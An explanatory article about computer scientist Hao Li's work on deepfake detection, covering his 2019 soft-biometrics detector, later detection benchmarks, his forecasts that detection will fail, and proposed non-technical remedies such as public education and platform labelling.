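# Hao Li on the limits of deepfake detection

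## Who Hao Li is and the detector he helped to build

Hao Li (born 1981) is a German computer scientist who builds software for creating and animating digital human faces. He has also helped build software that detects the kind of fake video such tools can produce. He runs Pinscreen, a digital avatar company he co-founded, and is a professor at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. Since 2019 he has argued publicly that any deepfake detector works only for a time.

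Li came to the subject through film effects. His specialty was face tracking, in which software records how a face moves from frame to frame so that an artist can transfer the movement to another face. Paul Walker, an actor in *Furious 7*, died halfway through filming, and nobody had scanned his face. According to MIT Technology Review's *The world’s top deepfake artist is wrestling with the monster he created*, from August 2019, the production used Li's technology to paste Walker's face onto his two brothers, who stood in for him in more than 200 scenes. The World Economic Forum's *Hao Li*, a 2026 profile, also credits him with tracking techniques behind Animoji, the animated characters on Apple's iPhone X.

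Li was an associate professor at the University of Southern California (USC) and, according to the USC Vision and Graphics Lab's *Hao Li*, directed that laboratory. He later held a fellowship at the University of California, Berkeley. MBZUAI's *Hao Li* now lists him as dean of its undergraduate division and director of its Metaverse Center. Pinscreen has operated while he held these posts. In *5 Q's for Hao Li*, an interview from his USC years, New asked how close the company's technology was to deepfake software. Li answered that the methods overlapped, but that Pinscreen generated a complete 3D avatar from one photograph, in real time, and made deepfakes mostly as a side project to raise awareness.

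### Deepfakes, generators and detectors

A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording made or altered with deep learning so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Shruti Agarwal, in *Detecting Synthetic Faces by Understanding Real Faces* (2021), traces the word to a Reddit user named "deepfakes", who in 2017 began inserting celebrities' faces into pornography. Video deepfakes of people come in three main kinds. A face-swap puts one person's face onto another's head. A lip-sync fake alters mainly the mouth in a real video to match new audio. In a puppet-master fake, a performer's movements on camera control the target's head and face.

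A generator is a model that produces synthetic or altered media, and a detector is software that judges whether a piece of media is synthetic or altered. Many deepfake generators of the late 2010s were trained as part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), a design that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014. In a GAN, engineers train two networks together, one that makes images and one that tries to tell them from real examples. When the judging network spots a fake, training adjusts the image-making network so that its next attempt is harder to spot, and the judging network improves in turn. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at Berkeley, told PBS's *Why deepfake videos are becoming more difficult to detect* that this exchange runs a few billion times in rapid succession. The result is a generator that makes plausible faces.

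### How Li came to work with Hany Farid

Media forensics is the study of traces that show whether and how someone manipulated a recording. DARPA, the US defence research agency, began its Media Forensics (MediFor) programme in 2016. According to DARPA's *MediFor*, the aim was a single platform that would automatically detect manipulations, detail how they were made and assess the overall integrity of an image or video.

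In 2019 Matt Turek, who managed the MediFor programme, asked Li to demonstrate his fakes to its researchers, and Li then began collaborating with Farid. MIT Technology Review described the collaboration as a game of cat and mouse in which Li made deepfakes for Farid to catch, then refined them to evade detection. *Deep Fakes*, a USC news article (Blumenthal, 2019), similarly reports that half of the team generated fakes for the other half to find. Google, Microsoft and DARPA paid for the work.

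The team expected the visible flaws in deepfakes to disappear within a few years. At a conference in September 2019, covered in MIT Technology Review's *The world’s top deepfake artist*, Li said that he and Farid were working on "an approach that assumes that deepfakes will be perfect". He must have meant undetectable to the eye, because there would be no point in building a detector if software couldn't detect the fakes either.

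DARPA's successor programme, Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), ran from 2020 to September 2024. It looked for errors of meaning, such as mismatched earrings on a generated face. According to DARPA's *SemaFor*, the programme also aimed to infer where a fake came from and whether its maker meant harm.

### How the 2019 detector works

The collaboration produced *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* (Agarwal, Farid et al., 2019), a paper by Li and five co-authors. The paper starts from the weaknesses of existing detectors. One detector looked for missing blinks, because early generators had been trained on photographs that rarely showed closed eyes. Soon after that method was published, the next generators produced faces that blinked. Other detectors searched for faint irregularities in the pixels, which anyone can remove by compressing or resizing the file.

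The team looked for coarser signs in how a particular person moves. Agarwal had watched hours of Barack Obama's weekly addresses and noticed that whenever he said "Hi, everybody" he moved his head up to one side and then pursed his lips, as she recalled in Neuroscience News' *Researchers use facial quirks to unmask ‘deepfakes’*. Such habits are soft biometrics, which help to identify a person but less reliably than a fingerprint does. A face-swap or puppet-master fake shows the performer's habits instead of those of the person depicted, while in a lip-sync fake the mouth no longer moves with the rest of the face.

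To turn this into software, the researchers first collected YouTube videos of five American politicians: Obama, Hillary Clinton, Bernie Sanders, Donald Trump and Elizabeth Warren. They kept only stretches in which the person talked for at least ten seconds, mostly facing a fairly steady camera, with no other face in view. This left 27 usable hours from about 48 hours of downloads. They cut these into ten-second clips, starting a new one every five frames.

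A free program called OpenFace2 then measured the face in every frame. Sixteen of the measurements were "action units", standard codes for facial muscle movements such as raising the inner brow or dimpling the cheek. The team added two angles of head rotation, the width of the mouth and the gap between the lips, for a total of 20 measurements.

The next step took every possible pair of measurements and asked how closely the two moved together over the clip. The gauge was the Pearson correlation:

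r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

x and y are the two measurements in each frame, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages over the clip. The result is +1 when the two rise and fall together in exact proportion, −1 when one rises in exact proportion as the other falls, and near 0 when they have no linear relation.

The raising of the upper lip and the width of the mouth were the pair of measurements that best separated real from fake Obama videos. In an invented example with five frames instead of 300, the lip readings are 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 and the mouth widths are 50, 52, 53, 52, 51 millimetres, which gives a correlation of about 0.94. If an impersonator raised the lip in the same way but the mouth measured 52, 51, 52, 51, 52, the correlation would drop to about −0.22. Neither movement looks odd by itself, but the two go together differently. The correlation for each pair is one feature.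 Twenty measurements form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, so each clip becomes a list of 190 numbers.

Li gave New the more everyday example of someone who blinks when they start to smile. But the published model leaves out blinking because the team found it wasn't distinctive enough.

The last component is a one-class support vector machine, a classifier that learns from examples of a single category. In the 190-dimensional space, it draws a boundary around the authentic clips of one politician. A new clip gets a positive score and counts as real if it falls inside the boundary, and gets a negative score and counts as fake if it falls outside. For a longer segment, the software takes the median score of its clips.

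Training on authentic footage alone meant the researchers did not need a representative set of fakes, which nobody could collect while generators were changing so quickly. It also avoided a weakness of classifiers trained only to separate Obama from strangers. When the researchers plotted their data, lip-sync fakes of Obama lay much nearer to the real Obama than to random strangers, so such a classifier would have passed almost all of those fakes as genuine.

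### What the tests found

The team tested each model against real footage of other people, footage of comedians impersonating the politician, and face-swaps that put the politician's face onto those comedians. For Obama, they added lip-sync and puppet-master fakes. They made the puppet-master fakes with paGAN, a generator Li had co-developed.

They reported accuracy as the area under the curve, or AUC. If someone picks one genuine clip and one fake clip at random, the AUC is the chance that the detector gives the genuine one the higher score. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a flawless detector 1.0. These are the results in *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* for ten-second clips with all 190 features:

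| Politician | Usable real footage (hours) | Other people | Impersonators | Face-swap | Lip-sync | Puppet-master |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | 12.5 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Clinton | 2.4 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 | not tested | not tested |
| Sanders | 4.1 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 | not tested | not tested |
| Trump | 6.1 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.90 | not tested | not tested |
| Warren | 2.2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | not tested | not tested |

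Lip-sync fakes were the hardest to detect because they leave most of the real person's movements intact. The team raised its score on them from 0.83 to 0.95 by cutting the 190 features to the 29 most useful. However, the researchers chose those 29 using a tenth of their test material, including fakes of all three kinds, so the 0.95, unlike the 0.83, came from a method developed with more than authentic video.

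Recompression defeats many pixel-based detectors but had little effect on the 29-feature model. After the team saved the Obama videos again at much lower quality, the model scored 0.93 on face-swaps, 0.92 on lip-sync fakes and 0.96 on puppet-master fakes. FaceForensics++, a leading pixel-based detector of the time, scored 0.84 on the face-swaps at high quality and 0.71 at low quality. It did no better than chance on lip-sync fakes, which were not in its training data.

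In June 2019 MIT Technology Review's *A new deepfake detection tool should keep world leaders safe—for now* put the detector's accuracy at "at least 92%", and Biometric Update's *Researchers develop “soft biometrics” from facial expressions to detect deepfakes* put it between 92 and 96 percent. The 92% figure most likely comes from the 0.92 for recompressed lip-sync fakes, though Trump's average AUC was also 0.92. The detector scored below 0.92 in some tests, with 0.90 on Trump's face-swaps and 0.83 on Obama's lip-sync fakes before the team pruned the features.

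An AUC of 0.92 also does not mean that the detector is right 92% of the time. How often it errs depends on the threshold its user sets. The paper reports that when the threshold was strict enough to let through only 1% of Trump face-swaps, the model recognised 31% of genuine Trump clips and rejected the rest. Against Obama lip-sync fakes, with the full feature set, it recognised 30% of genuine clips. The Obama figure rose considerably when the model assessed whole segments, reaching 70% against lip-sync fakes and 96% against face-swaps.

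There was also little fake footage. Agarwal, who reprints the results in her doctoral thesis, gives 0.11 hours (under seven minutes) of face-swaps for Obama. Warren's came to less than three minutes. The clip counts are far larger (1,691 for Obama) only because neighbouring clips share nearly all their frames.

### Where the method breaks down

The detector needs hours of video of a known person and a new model for each one, which is feasible for a president but hardly feasible for a private citizen. It also performs worse on short clips. The Obama model's average AUC was 0.80 with two-second clips, compared with 0.96 with ten-second clips.

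A change of context reduced the detector's performance the most. Agarwal and her co-authors had trained the Obama model on weekly addresses, and it worked well on other videos in which he spoke to the camera. When they tested it on interviews in which he faced the interviewer, paused more and looked down while thinking, the average AUC fell to 0.61, not far above guessing. Retraining with interview footage raised it only to 0.82. The model had learned how Obama moves when he delivers an address, not how he moves in general, so it could classify a genuine but unusual recording as fake.

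A generator might also learn the mannerisms. Farid pointed out in BBC Science Focus' *Deepfakes* that the systems of the time were designed mainly to make each frame believable, with no guarantee that the frames together would move like the person. Li told MIT Technology Review in June 2019 that the next step for a forger would be to "synthesize motions and behaviors based on prior observations", and he expected forgers to manage this eventually. His team withheld its code for this reason. The 2019 tests included no fake designed to copy a politician's habits. The lip-sync fakes come closest, since they keep most of those habits from real footage, and they were the hardest to detect.

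### From faces to words, and later detectors

Li's next detection paper with Agarwal, *Watch Those Words* (Agarwal, Hu and colleagues, 2021), addressed this weak spot. Its title page lists him under Pinscreen. The paper returns to Obama's greeting. He tilts his head when he says "Hi", but not every time he makes the sounds that form the word. A lip-sync fake may keep a politician's real movements but pair them with the wrong words. So the researchers transcribed each video, measured how far each part of the face and head moved during each word, and trained a small classifier for every common word in a person's vocabulary. They then combined the results for all the words in a video into one score.

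Across four politicians and two talk-show hosts, the average AUC was 0.94 on lip-sync fakes from a generator called Wav2Lip, 0.87 on face-swaps and 0.90 on impersonators. The Wav2Lip score is somewhat inflated because the training data included Wav2Lip fakes, but the method also scored 0.97 on lip-sync fakes that the researchers had gathered from elsewhere and kept out of training. They ran the 2019 detector on the same material, and it scored 0.63 on the Wav2Lip fakes and 0.60 on the gathered ones, far below the 0.95 it had achieved for Obama alone. It did better on face-swaps, scoring 0.85.

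The new method needed about an hour of footage per person, and the team had validated it only for English. Agarwal and colleagues expected it to keep working against more advanced deepfakes because it does not depend on visual flaws, but they conceded that almost any detection method could help someone make better fakes.

Other work has tried to avoid needing a separate model for each person. In her thesis, Agarwal describes a network that learned from nearly 6,000 people how facial behaviour differs between individuals and could then handle people it had never seen. It still needs authentic reference video for comparison, and it catches only face-swaps. *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (2022) instead describes a model of one person, Ukraine's president, based on his face, gestures and voice. Scimex's *AI good at spotting a deepfake video* cites a reported accuracy of 99.9%,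 but that result is for one heavily filmed person. The 2022 paper calls such models impractical for people without hours of footage and warns that mannerisms may not carry over from a formal address to an unscripted interview.

By 2025 the research had moved on to another biometric cue. *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads* (2025) measures how much a face's apparent identity varies over the length of a video. In face-swaps this variation can be abnormally large or abnormally small. The paper attributes large variation to errors in mapping one face onto another, and small variation to the generator missing complex expressions. In *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025), DARPA announced that the Digital Safety Research Institute would take over the open detection contests from its SemaFor programme. Li has continued to work on both creating and detecting manipulated media. His 2026 World Economic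 Forum profile lists Pinscreen's face replacement and lip synchronisation for film and television alongside his detection research.

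## Why Li expects detection to fail, and how his forecasts turned out

Li did not expect his own detector to last. In The Verge's *Deepfake detection algorithms will never be enough* (2019), published shortly after the soft-biometrics paper, he said that any deepfake detector would work only for a short while. He also said that at some point it would probably become impossible to detect fakes. The second prediction doesn't follow from the first, because detectors could keep failing for decades and people could keep replacing them with new ones that work.

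### How fakes catch up with detectors

Li argues that makers of fakes can learn what to fix from a published detector. His example was the test for missing blinks, which a paper called *In Ictu Oculi* introduced in June 2018. In August, according to the consultancy HFS Research, another team published Deep Video Portraits, a system with a component just for reproducing blinks. Li and his co-authors wrote in *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* that such systems had made the blink test less effective. But two months is very little time to design, build and publish such a system, so its makers had probably been working on blinking already. The episode shows how quickly a clue can lose its value, but it is weaker evidence that publishing the clue was the cause.

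A clue can also disappear without anyone trying to remove it. Each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin, and some detectors relied on the assumption that a fake face would have no pulse. In 2025 researchers found that high-quality deepfakes unintentionally keep the heartbeat of their source video. In *Another Move in the Deepfake Creation/Detection Arms Race*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2025) reported the researchers' suggestion to look instead at how blood flow varies across the face, and predicted that generators would start to mimic that too.

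A forger who can run a detector has an advantage over one who can only read about it. "You can basically train another one to fool it," Li told the journalist Danny Fortson in late 2019. This is how a GAN works, with the outside detector replacing the judging network. But a generator trained this way learns to fool one particular detector, and a different one may still catch its fakes.

Li's team withheld its code because of what he called, in the June 2019 interview with MIT Technology Review, "an arms race between digital manipulations and the ability to detect those". Withholding the code makes it harder to train a generator against the detector, although the published paper still describes which facial movements the software measures. The detector is also harder for journalists and other researchers to use or check without the code. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor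 and Ovadya, 2021) describes this trade-off, in which a detector becomes easier to circumvent as it becomes more accessible. Drawing on the views of academics, technology platforms, media organisations and civil society groups, the paper concludes that there is no single best way to handle it.

The last step of Li's argument is that "videos are just pixels, ultimately," as he told The Verge. A digital video is a list of numbers that give the colour of each pixel in each frame, and a computer can write any list that a camera can record. So a fake could in principle match a genuine recording completely. Li went further when he told Fortson that the process "has to converge to something where you get every pixel right". That doesn't follow, because a perfect fake may be possible even if no training method ever finds it.

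### The best any detector could do

Elementary probability makes this last step more precise. The illustration is not Li's own. Let P(x) be the probability that a real recording is the video x, and let Q(x) be the probability that a fake is x. The total variation distance between the two distributions, or TV, is

TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where the sum runs over all possible videos. TV is 0 when fakes and real recordings follow the same distribution, and 1 when the two have no videos in common.

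A detector labels some set of videos, A, as real and all the others as fake. If a test contains equal numbers of real and fake items, then

accuracy = ½P(A) + ½[1 − Q(A)] = ½ + ½[P(A) − Q(A)]

The difference P(A) − Q(A) is largest when A contains exactly the videos that are more probable as real recordings than as fakes, and it then equals TV. So the best possible accuracy is

½ + TV/2

The best detector is right 90% of the time if TV is 0.8, but only 55% of the time if TV is 0.1, which is barely better than chance.

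Suppose every video belongs to one of three types, which make up 50%, 30% and 20% of real recordings and 40%, 30% and 30% of fakes. TV is then ½(0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1. The best detector labels the first type real and the third type fake, and its label for the second doesn't affect its average accuracy. If it labels the second type real, it recognises 80% of the real recordings and catches 30% of the fakes, which averages to 55%.

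Li is therefore right that no software can do better than guessing against a perfect fake, where TV is 0. Whether generators will ever reach a TV of 0 is a separate question. Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* that they are getting closer. Many recent generators are diffusion models, which make an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The paper argues that these models match real footage more closely than GANs do, and so raise the error rate of even the best possible detector. However, the similarity scores it cites do not measure TV, so they can't show how much better than guessing a detector could still do.

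If a detector scores 95% on a balanced test, TV for that kind of material must be at least about 0.9, because no detector can beat the bound. A low score is hard to interpret, because the fakes may be nearly perfect or the detector may be poor.

TV also depends on the amount of footage. Suppose that one moment of video gives a clue that is right 55% of the time. Someone who went with the majority of 100 independent clues like this would be right about 84% of the time. Neighbouring moments resemble each other, so the real gain is smaller, but Li's own detector did much better with ten-second clips than with two-second ones.

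The formula also covers only what is in the pixels. A flawless video of a minister speaking in Paris will not convince anyone who knows she was on live television in Rome at the time. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) used outside facts when they sorted suspicious media into real and fake. They ran reverse image searches, looked for the original source and compared clips with full-length recordings.

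### Li's forecasts from 2019 to 2021

Li's forecasts differed in whether they were about people or software spotting fakes, and in whether they concerned specialists like himself or anyone with a phone. In June 2019 he told MIT Technology Review that he would not be surprised if "in a year or two" any end user could create artificial humans who looked real.

On 18 September 2019, at an MIT Technology Review conference, Li guessed that deepfakes would be perfect "in two to three years". Two days later he told CNBC that "perfectly real" videos would be accessible to everyday people in six to twelve months. The Star's *'Perfectly real' deepfake videos likely publicly accessible within six months* (2019) gives both dates.

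When CNBC asked why the timeline had changed, Li said that recent developments had led him to "recalibrate", according to Business Insider. He mentioned Zao, a Chinese app that could use a single photograph to put a user's face into film scenes. But he had already mentioned Zao on 18 September, so the app can't fully explain why his forecast shrank by at least a year in two days. He also told CNBC that most deepfakes were still easy to spot with the naked eye.

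Li made his strongest claim about detection software on 2 October, in WBUR's *Perfect Deepfake Tech Could Arrive Sooner Than Expected*. He said that "the best possible algorithm will not be able to distinguish" a perfect deepfake from a real video. He again thought the technology could reach this point in as little as six to twelve months.

In January 2020, Li told the BBC at the World Economic Forum in Davos, "We are already at the point where you can't tell the difference." The BBC's reporter found Li's live face-swapping demonstration more comical than sinister, but could not tell an unreleased fake video of a world leader from a real one. Li was referring to what people can detect by eye. He had his own detection tool at the time and expected criminals to try to get around it.

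In October 2021 Li spoke at a defence technology summit in Singapore. According to the broadcaster CNA's *Deep dive into deepfakes*, he said it was "still difficult" for an average person to make a really good deepfake because it took advanced production techniques. So by his own account, his forecasts about everyday users had not come true.

Later tests with human viewers help assess Li's forecasts about what the eye can detect. Hasan and colleagues showed silent five-second clips to 271 people and averaged their ratings of each clip. The averaged ratings separated real from fake with an AUC of 0.93. On fakes from four generators that the researchers single out as state of the art, viewers labelled only 47.5% as fake, but the AUC was still 0.91. Viewers therefore found most of these fakes more suspicious than the real clips, even when they didn't label them fake. One person would probably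 do worse than the pooled group.

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 271 real clips of people speaking and made 2,420 fakes with seven newer generators, including four commercial systems accessed through a paid online platform in March 2026. Viewers caught 52.6% of the fakes and recognised 76.0% of the real clips, an average of 64% over the two groups. A person who guessed at random and accepted 76% of real clips would also accept 76% of fakes, and so would catch only 24% of them. The viewers' 52.6% was therefore above chance, although the researchers call it near chance.

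Fakes did not yet look perfect in 2026, although many individual clips passed as real. Fakes had also become much easier to make. Shykula and colleagues produced the commercial clips from written descriptions, as an everyday user could, but they did so more than five years after Li's deadline of September 2020.

| Date | What Li said | Eye or software | Whose fakes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
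| June 2019 | Any end user might create lifelike humans in a year or two | Eye | Everyday users | Missed, by Li's own account in October 2021 |
| 18 September 2019 | Perfect in two to three years | Probably the eye | Not specified | Missed: viewers still beat chance in 2026 |
| 20 September 2019 | "Perfectly real" in 6 to 12 months | Mainly the eye | Everyday users | Missed, by Li's own account in October 2021 |
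| 2 October 2019 | The best algorithm will fail against perfect fakes, possibly within 6 to 12 months | Software | Not specified | Date missed, though true of a perfect fake |
| January 2020 | Already impossible to tell | Eye | Specialists | Plausible for Li's best clips, but not for deepfakes in general |
| October 2021 | Good fakes "still difficult" for an average person | Not specified | Everyday users | A fair description then, out of date by 2026 |

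### The Bolsonaro video and Li's later statements

As evidence that software was failing too, Li showed the Singapore summit a high-definition deepfake of Jair Bolsonaro, then president of Brazil, giving a speech. He said none of the state-of-the-art detectors of 2020 had found manipulation in any frame. His evidence was a single video that he had chosen himself, and CNA's article doesn't name the detectors or give their scores.

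A deepfake also didn't have to be nearly perfect to get past the detectors of 2020. Facebook ran a detection contest that year with more than 2,000 participants. According to *Can Tech Save Us From Deepfakes?*, the winning model scored 82.56% on Facebook's own test data but only 65.18% on a further test.

Seven months before the summit, Li made two statements about detection that conflict as he worded them. In *An interview with Hao Li* (Vitagliano, 2021), he said that people could already make content that was "practically undetectable". He said "practically" because detection technology "will catch up eventually", though the naked eye would not be able to tell. Later in the interview, he said that generated content would soon be "impossible to detect" and that the aim should be to make such content harder to produce. The two statements would be consistent if the second was also about the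 naked eye, but Li didn't say so, and he went on to compare deepfakes with spam, which filters have never fully stopped.

In February 2024, while describing his university's own work on detection, Li told Cody Combs in *Why the deepfake video detection race is heating up* that "it's becoming more and more difficult to create an undetectable deepfake". He said detection research around the world was quickly catching up. This is nearly the reverse of what he had said in 2019, and he did not explain why he had changed his mind.

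### How detectors cope with new fakes

Recent tests mostly support Li's claim that detectors become outdated. For *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (2025), Richings, Leblanc and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute trained a detector on a collection of real and fake webcam videos. It caught 98.7% of fakes made with the techniques in its training data, but only 64.2% of fakes made with techniques about six months newer. Better fakes only partly explain the drop, because the newer collection also included a kind of fake missing from the older one, a talking avatar made from a single photograph. In the reverse test, a detector trained on the newer collection wrongly flagged 24% of the real videos in the older one as fake.

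*Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (2025) describes a similar test with images. The researchers trained detectors on images from a sequence of past generators, then tested them on images from the next one. They tried 618 combinations of training methods and settings, and none had an AUC above 0.594, where 0.5 is chance.

The results on fully generated video are worse. Shykula and colleagues tested nine published detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The detectors scored between 0.76 and 0.94 on a more recent collection of face manipulations, but between 0.44 and 0.70 on fully generated clips. This was a hard test because the detectors had learned to find altered faces, not entirely synthetic scenes.

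*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports tests of seven detectors on fake crisis footage from nine sources. The detectors' average AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.57, depending on the source. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of real videos, the detectors caught on average between 2.8% and 7.5% of the fakes, while random flagging would have caught 5%. Detectors' ranks on an established public benchmark correlated only weakly with their ranks on this footage (0.26 among the six detectors tested on both).

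The age of the training data is only part of the problem. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) reports on 21 generators released between 2016 and 2024. Newer generators were somewhat harder for the detector, but the correlation was weak (−0.30). The detector was good at detecting face-swaps, and its confidence remained a fairly reliable guide for those from 2016 through 2023. This suggests that detectors have more trouble with unfamiliar kinds of fakes than with recent ones.

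Retraining can restore much of the lost performance, which counts against Li's prediction that detection will become impossible. When Richings and colleagues trained their detector on the newer fakes, it caught 99.2% of them and recognised 99.7% of the real videos. By the bound above, TV for that material was about 0.99, so those fakes were far from perfect. But the webcam videos came from a controlled collection, and detection is harder on footage that people have edited and compressed.

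Defenders can also use the training loop that Li warned about. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) describe a product from their own company, BitMind, that runs a contest. It pays some participants to make fakes that fool the current detectors and others to build detectors that catch them. An early version scored 0.864 on video from generators missing from its training data, and a later version scored 0.936 on that video. The later version may have been trained on some of those generators, so the gain shows that regular updates help, but not that the product can catch fakes of a completely unknown kind.

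Detectors still struggle with fakes found in circulation. Chandra and colleagues collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024. The AUC of freely available detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. The best commercial products correctly classified 78% of the videos, 89% of the audio and 82% of the images. The audio figure is probably too high, because the team sometimes relied on commercial detectors to label the recordings. Training on part of the collection raised the AUC of one video detector from 0.63 to 0.82, a much smaller recovery than Richings and colleagues achieved with webcam footage.

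BitMind's product did slightly better than the best commercial detector on these videos, with an AUC of 0.82 against 0.79. But when Miyachi and Uys limited false alarms to 1% of real videos, BitMind's product caught only 24% of the fakes. Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high for a large platform. Delip Rao of the AI Foundation told The Verge in 2019 that Facebook received around 350 million images a day. If nearly all of them were genuine, a detector with that false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 3.5 million a day.

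Chandra and colleagues estimate that human analysts would classify at least 90% of the collection correctly. They base this on how rarely their own labellers disagreed, although two labellers can agree and both be wrong. They also left out every item that the labellers could not classify. A fake with no visible flaw and no traceable original would have ended up among those items, or among the recordings labelled real. The test therefore measures only how often detectors miss fakes that people have identified. Testing Li's prediction fully would require knowing how many fakes nobody has identified.

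## What Li would rely on besides detection

Li told The Verge in 2019 that some fakes would become undetectable and that the problem would need "a different type of approach". His ideas about that approach are scattered across interviews from 2019 to 2024, often in only a sentence or two. Most of them concern public education, social media platforms, the cost of making fakes and the law. He has said less about provenance, a verifiable record of a recording's origin and edits.

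### Educating the public

In March 2021 Li told Vitagliano that the first step was to "inoculate" people by educating them. One example in the interview was that someone could have hacked Li's email account and joined the video call using a deepfake of his face. An interviewer who knows this can happen might phone Li to check. Li added that knowing the risk was "just not enough".

He had already tried a version of this at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2020, where Pinscreen set up a screen that worked like a mirror. Li explained in fxguide's *Real-time “deepfakes”* that an ordinary webcam filmed each visitor while software swapped in the face of a celebrity such as Michelle Obama or Will Smith, at 25 frames per second. Thick-framed glasses could still cause errors. Other deepfake programs needed days of training for each new person. Li's team had trained its system on tens of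 thousands of frames of each celebrity beforehand, and used paGAN, the generator from the 2019 detector tests, to avoid training it on each visitor.

Li said that thousands of people tried the installation and that some asked how lawmakers could help prevent misuse. He concluded that it had "accomplished its purpose in raising awareness", but he gave no measure of what visitors had learned. Some visitors were mainly interested in commercial uses, and Pinscreen was developing the technology for sale. A live swap that looks comical, as it did to the BBC's reporter, might even reassure people that fakes are easy to spot.

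The Davos audience also had unusually good access to advice. Li told the BBC that deepfakes could be more dangerous in developing countries "where digital literacy is more limited", and could get people killed there. Detection software may also work less well in these places. Sam Gregory runs Witness, a human rights organisation that helps journalists check suspicious recordings. In Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* (2025), he said that fakes are harder to identify when the speech isn't in English or when detectors' training data includes few people like those shown.

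Teaching people to look for visual flaws has become less useful as the flaws disappear. By spring 2026, according to the University at Buffalo's *Deepfakes Are Getting Harder To Detect—and More Dangerous*, fakes could reliably fool nonexperts in low-resolution video calls and on social media. The European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform concludes that digital literacy now matters more, and recommends critical thinking and verification alongside technical tools and regulation. This change in teaching makes sense, but the recommendation is not trial evidence that it works. A trial would have to show people genuine recordings as well as fakes, because training that only makes people more suspicious would also lead them to reject real evidence.

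### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. Li described it to the BBC in January 2020 as "the first risk", saying that people were already using the existence of deepfakes to discredit real video. He listed it first, but the BBC reported that he considered political disinformation the greater threat. In 2018 João Doria, later governor of São Paulo, said that a video allegedly showing him at an orgy was a deepfake. He was accused of using this tactic, but nobody had been able to prove conclusively that the video was not a deepfake.

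Gregory described three audio cases that his organisation's experts had examined. In the first, a politician claimed that AI had produced recordings that turned out to be real. The second was also a real recording, of a politician calling a voter gullible and encouraging lying to them. The third was a walkie-talkie conversation in which a military leader called for the bombing of civilians, and the experts could not establish whether it was genuine.

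Detectors don't always settle such disputes. Tech Monitor's *How to win the war on deepfakes* describes a contested video from Myanmar that one company's software rated a deepfake with 98% certainty, while another company's system indicated it wasn't. Experts whom Witness consulted could not be sure either. A politician in such a dispute can cite whichever result suits them.

Awareness campaigns can make the problem worse. In MEL Magazine's *The Murky Future of Deepfaked Everything*, from around autumn 2019, Li said he was optimistic because people would "get immune about watching videos" and consider that a clip might have been manipulated. But a liar who dismisses a genuine recording as fake relies on the same doubt. Suppose a viewer sees 1,000 recordings, of which 10 are fake, and a campaign makes her 20 percentage points more likely to doubt any recording, real or fake. She will doubt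 two more fakes and 198 more genuine recordings. To avoid this, education would have to teach her how to check where a recording came from and when to accept it.

### Flagging and labelling by platforms

Li told Vitagliano that software should automatically flag suspicious content so that "someone can have a look at it before it starts spreading". In 2019 he had told The Verge that "at the minimum" platforms should label videos that automated systems identify as manipulated. At the Singapore summit in October 2021, covered in *Deep dive into deepfakes*, he imagined a button that viewers could press to check whether something was wrong with the lighting or the way a mouth moved.

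All three ideas depend on detectors, so they share the weaknesses Li pointed out. They also face the problem of scale that Delip Rao raised in The Verge: a detector with a 3% error rate that checked 350 million images a day would make 10.5 million mistakes daily.

Most of those mistakes would be false alarms. Suppose one image in 1,000 is fake and the detector is right 97% of the time on both real and fake images. Each day it would catch 339,500 of the 350,000 fakes, but it would also flag about 10.5 million genuine images. Only about 3% of the flagged images would be fake. If reviewers spent 30 seconds on each false alarm, the platform would need nearly 11,000 of them working eight-hour shifts every day.

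A platform could set a stricter threshold and miss more fakes, or it could review only posts that are starting to spread, which gives up part of what Li wanted. Rao pointed out that every false alarm also damages users' trust, and once people expect labels on fakes, they may take a missing label as a sign that a video is real.

### Judging intent and harm

Li has also suggested looking for the intention behind a video rather than for fakery. "The question is not really detecting the deepfake, it is detecting the intention," he told Threatpost, a security news site, in October 2019. That month he told WBUR that a data-driven system might be able to detect whether a video was meant to hurt people, and that this mattered most on social media platforms. He returned to the subject in MediaCat UK's *A not so bleak future*, from about 2021, and in 2024 he told Combs that a deepfake's origin and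 intention mattered as well as its detection.

Gregory estimated that AI-made content is harmless 99% of the time, so a system that flags all of it would mostly flag entertainment and everyday messages. Li gave the example of deepTomCruise, a TikTok account of Tom Cruise deepfakes, which he thought did the actor no harm. Looking for fakes also misses much of the deception online. Li told MediaCat UK that fake news doesn't need deepfakes, because a good photograph and a well-written article can be enough.

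A video's pixels don't contain its maker's intention. A comedian may post a fake speech as satire, and someone else may repost the same file as news. Software would need to analyze the caption, the account and the likely audience, and still apply some standard for what counts as satire. The legal scholar Kate Klonick, quoted in MEL Magazine, warned that more automated judgement makes "inaccuracies or censorship" more likely.

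Intent to deceive is also the wrong test for sexual deepfakes made without consent, which Gregory called the most widespread current threat. They harm the person depicted even if every viewer knows the video is fake. A platform can instead ask whether that person consented, which is a simpler question than what the maker intended.

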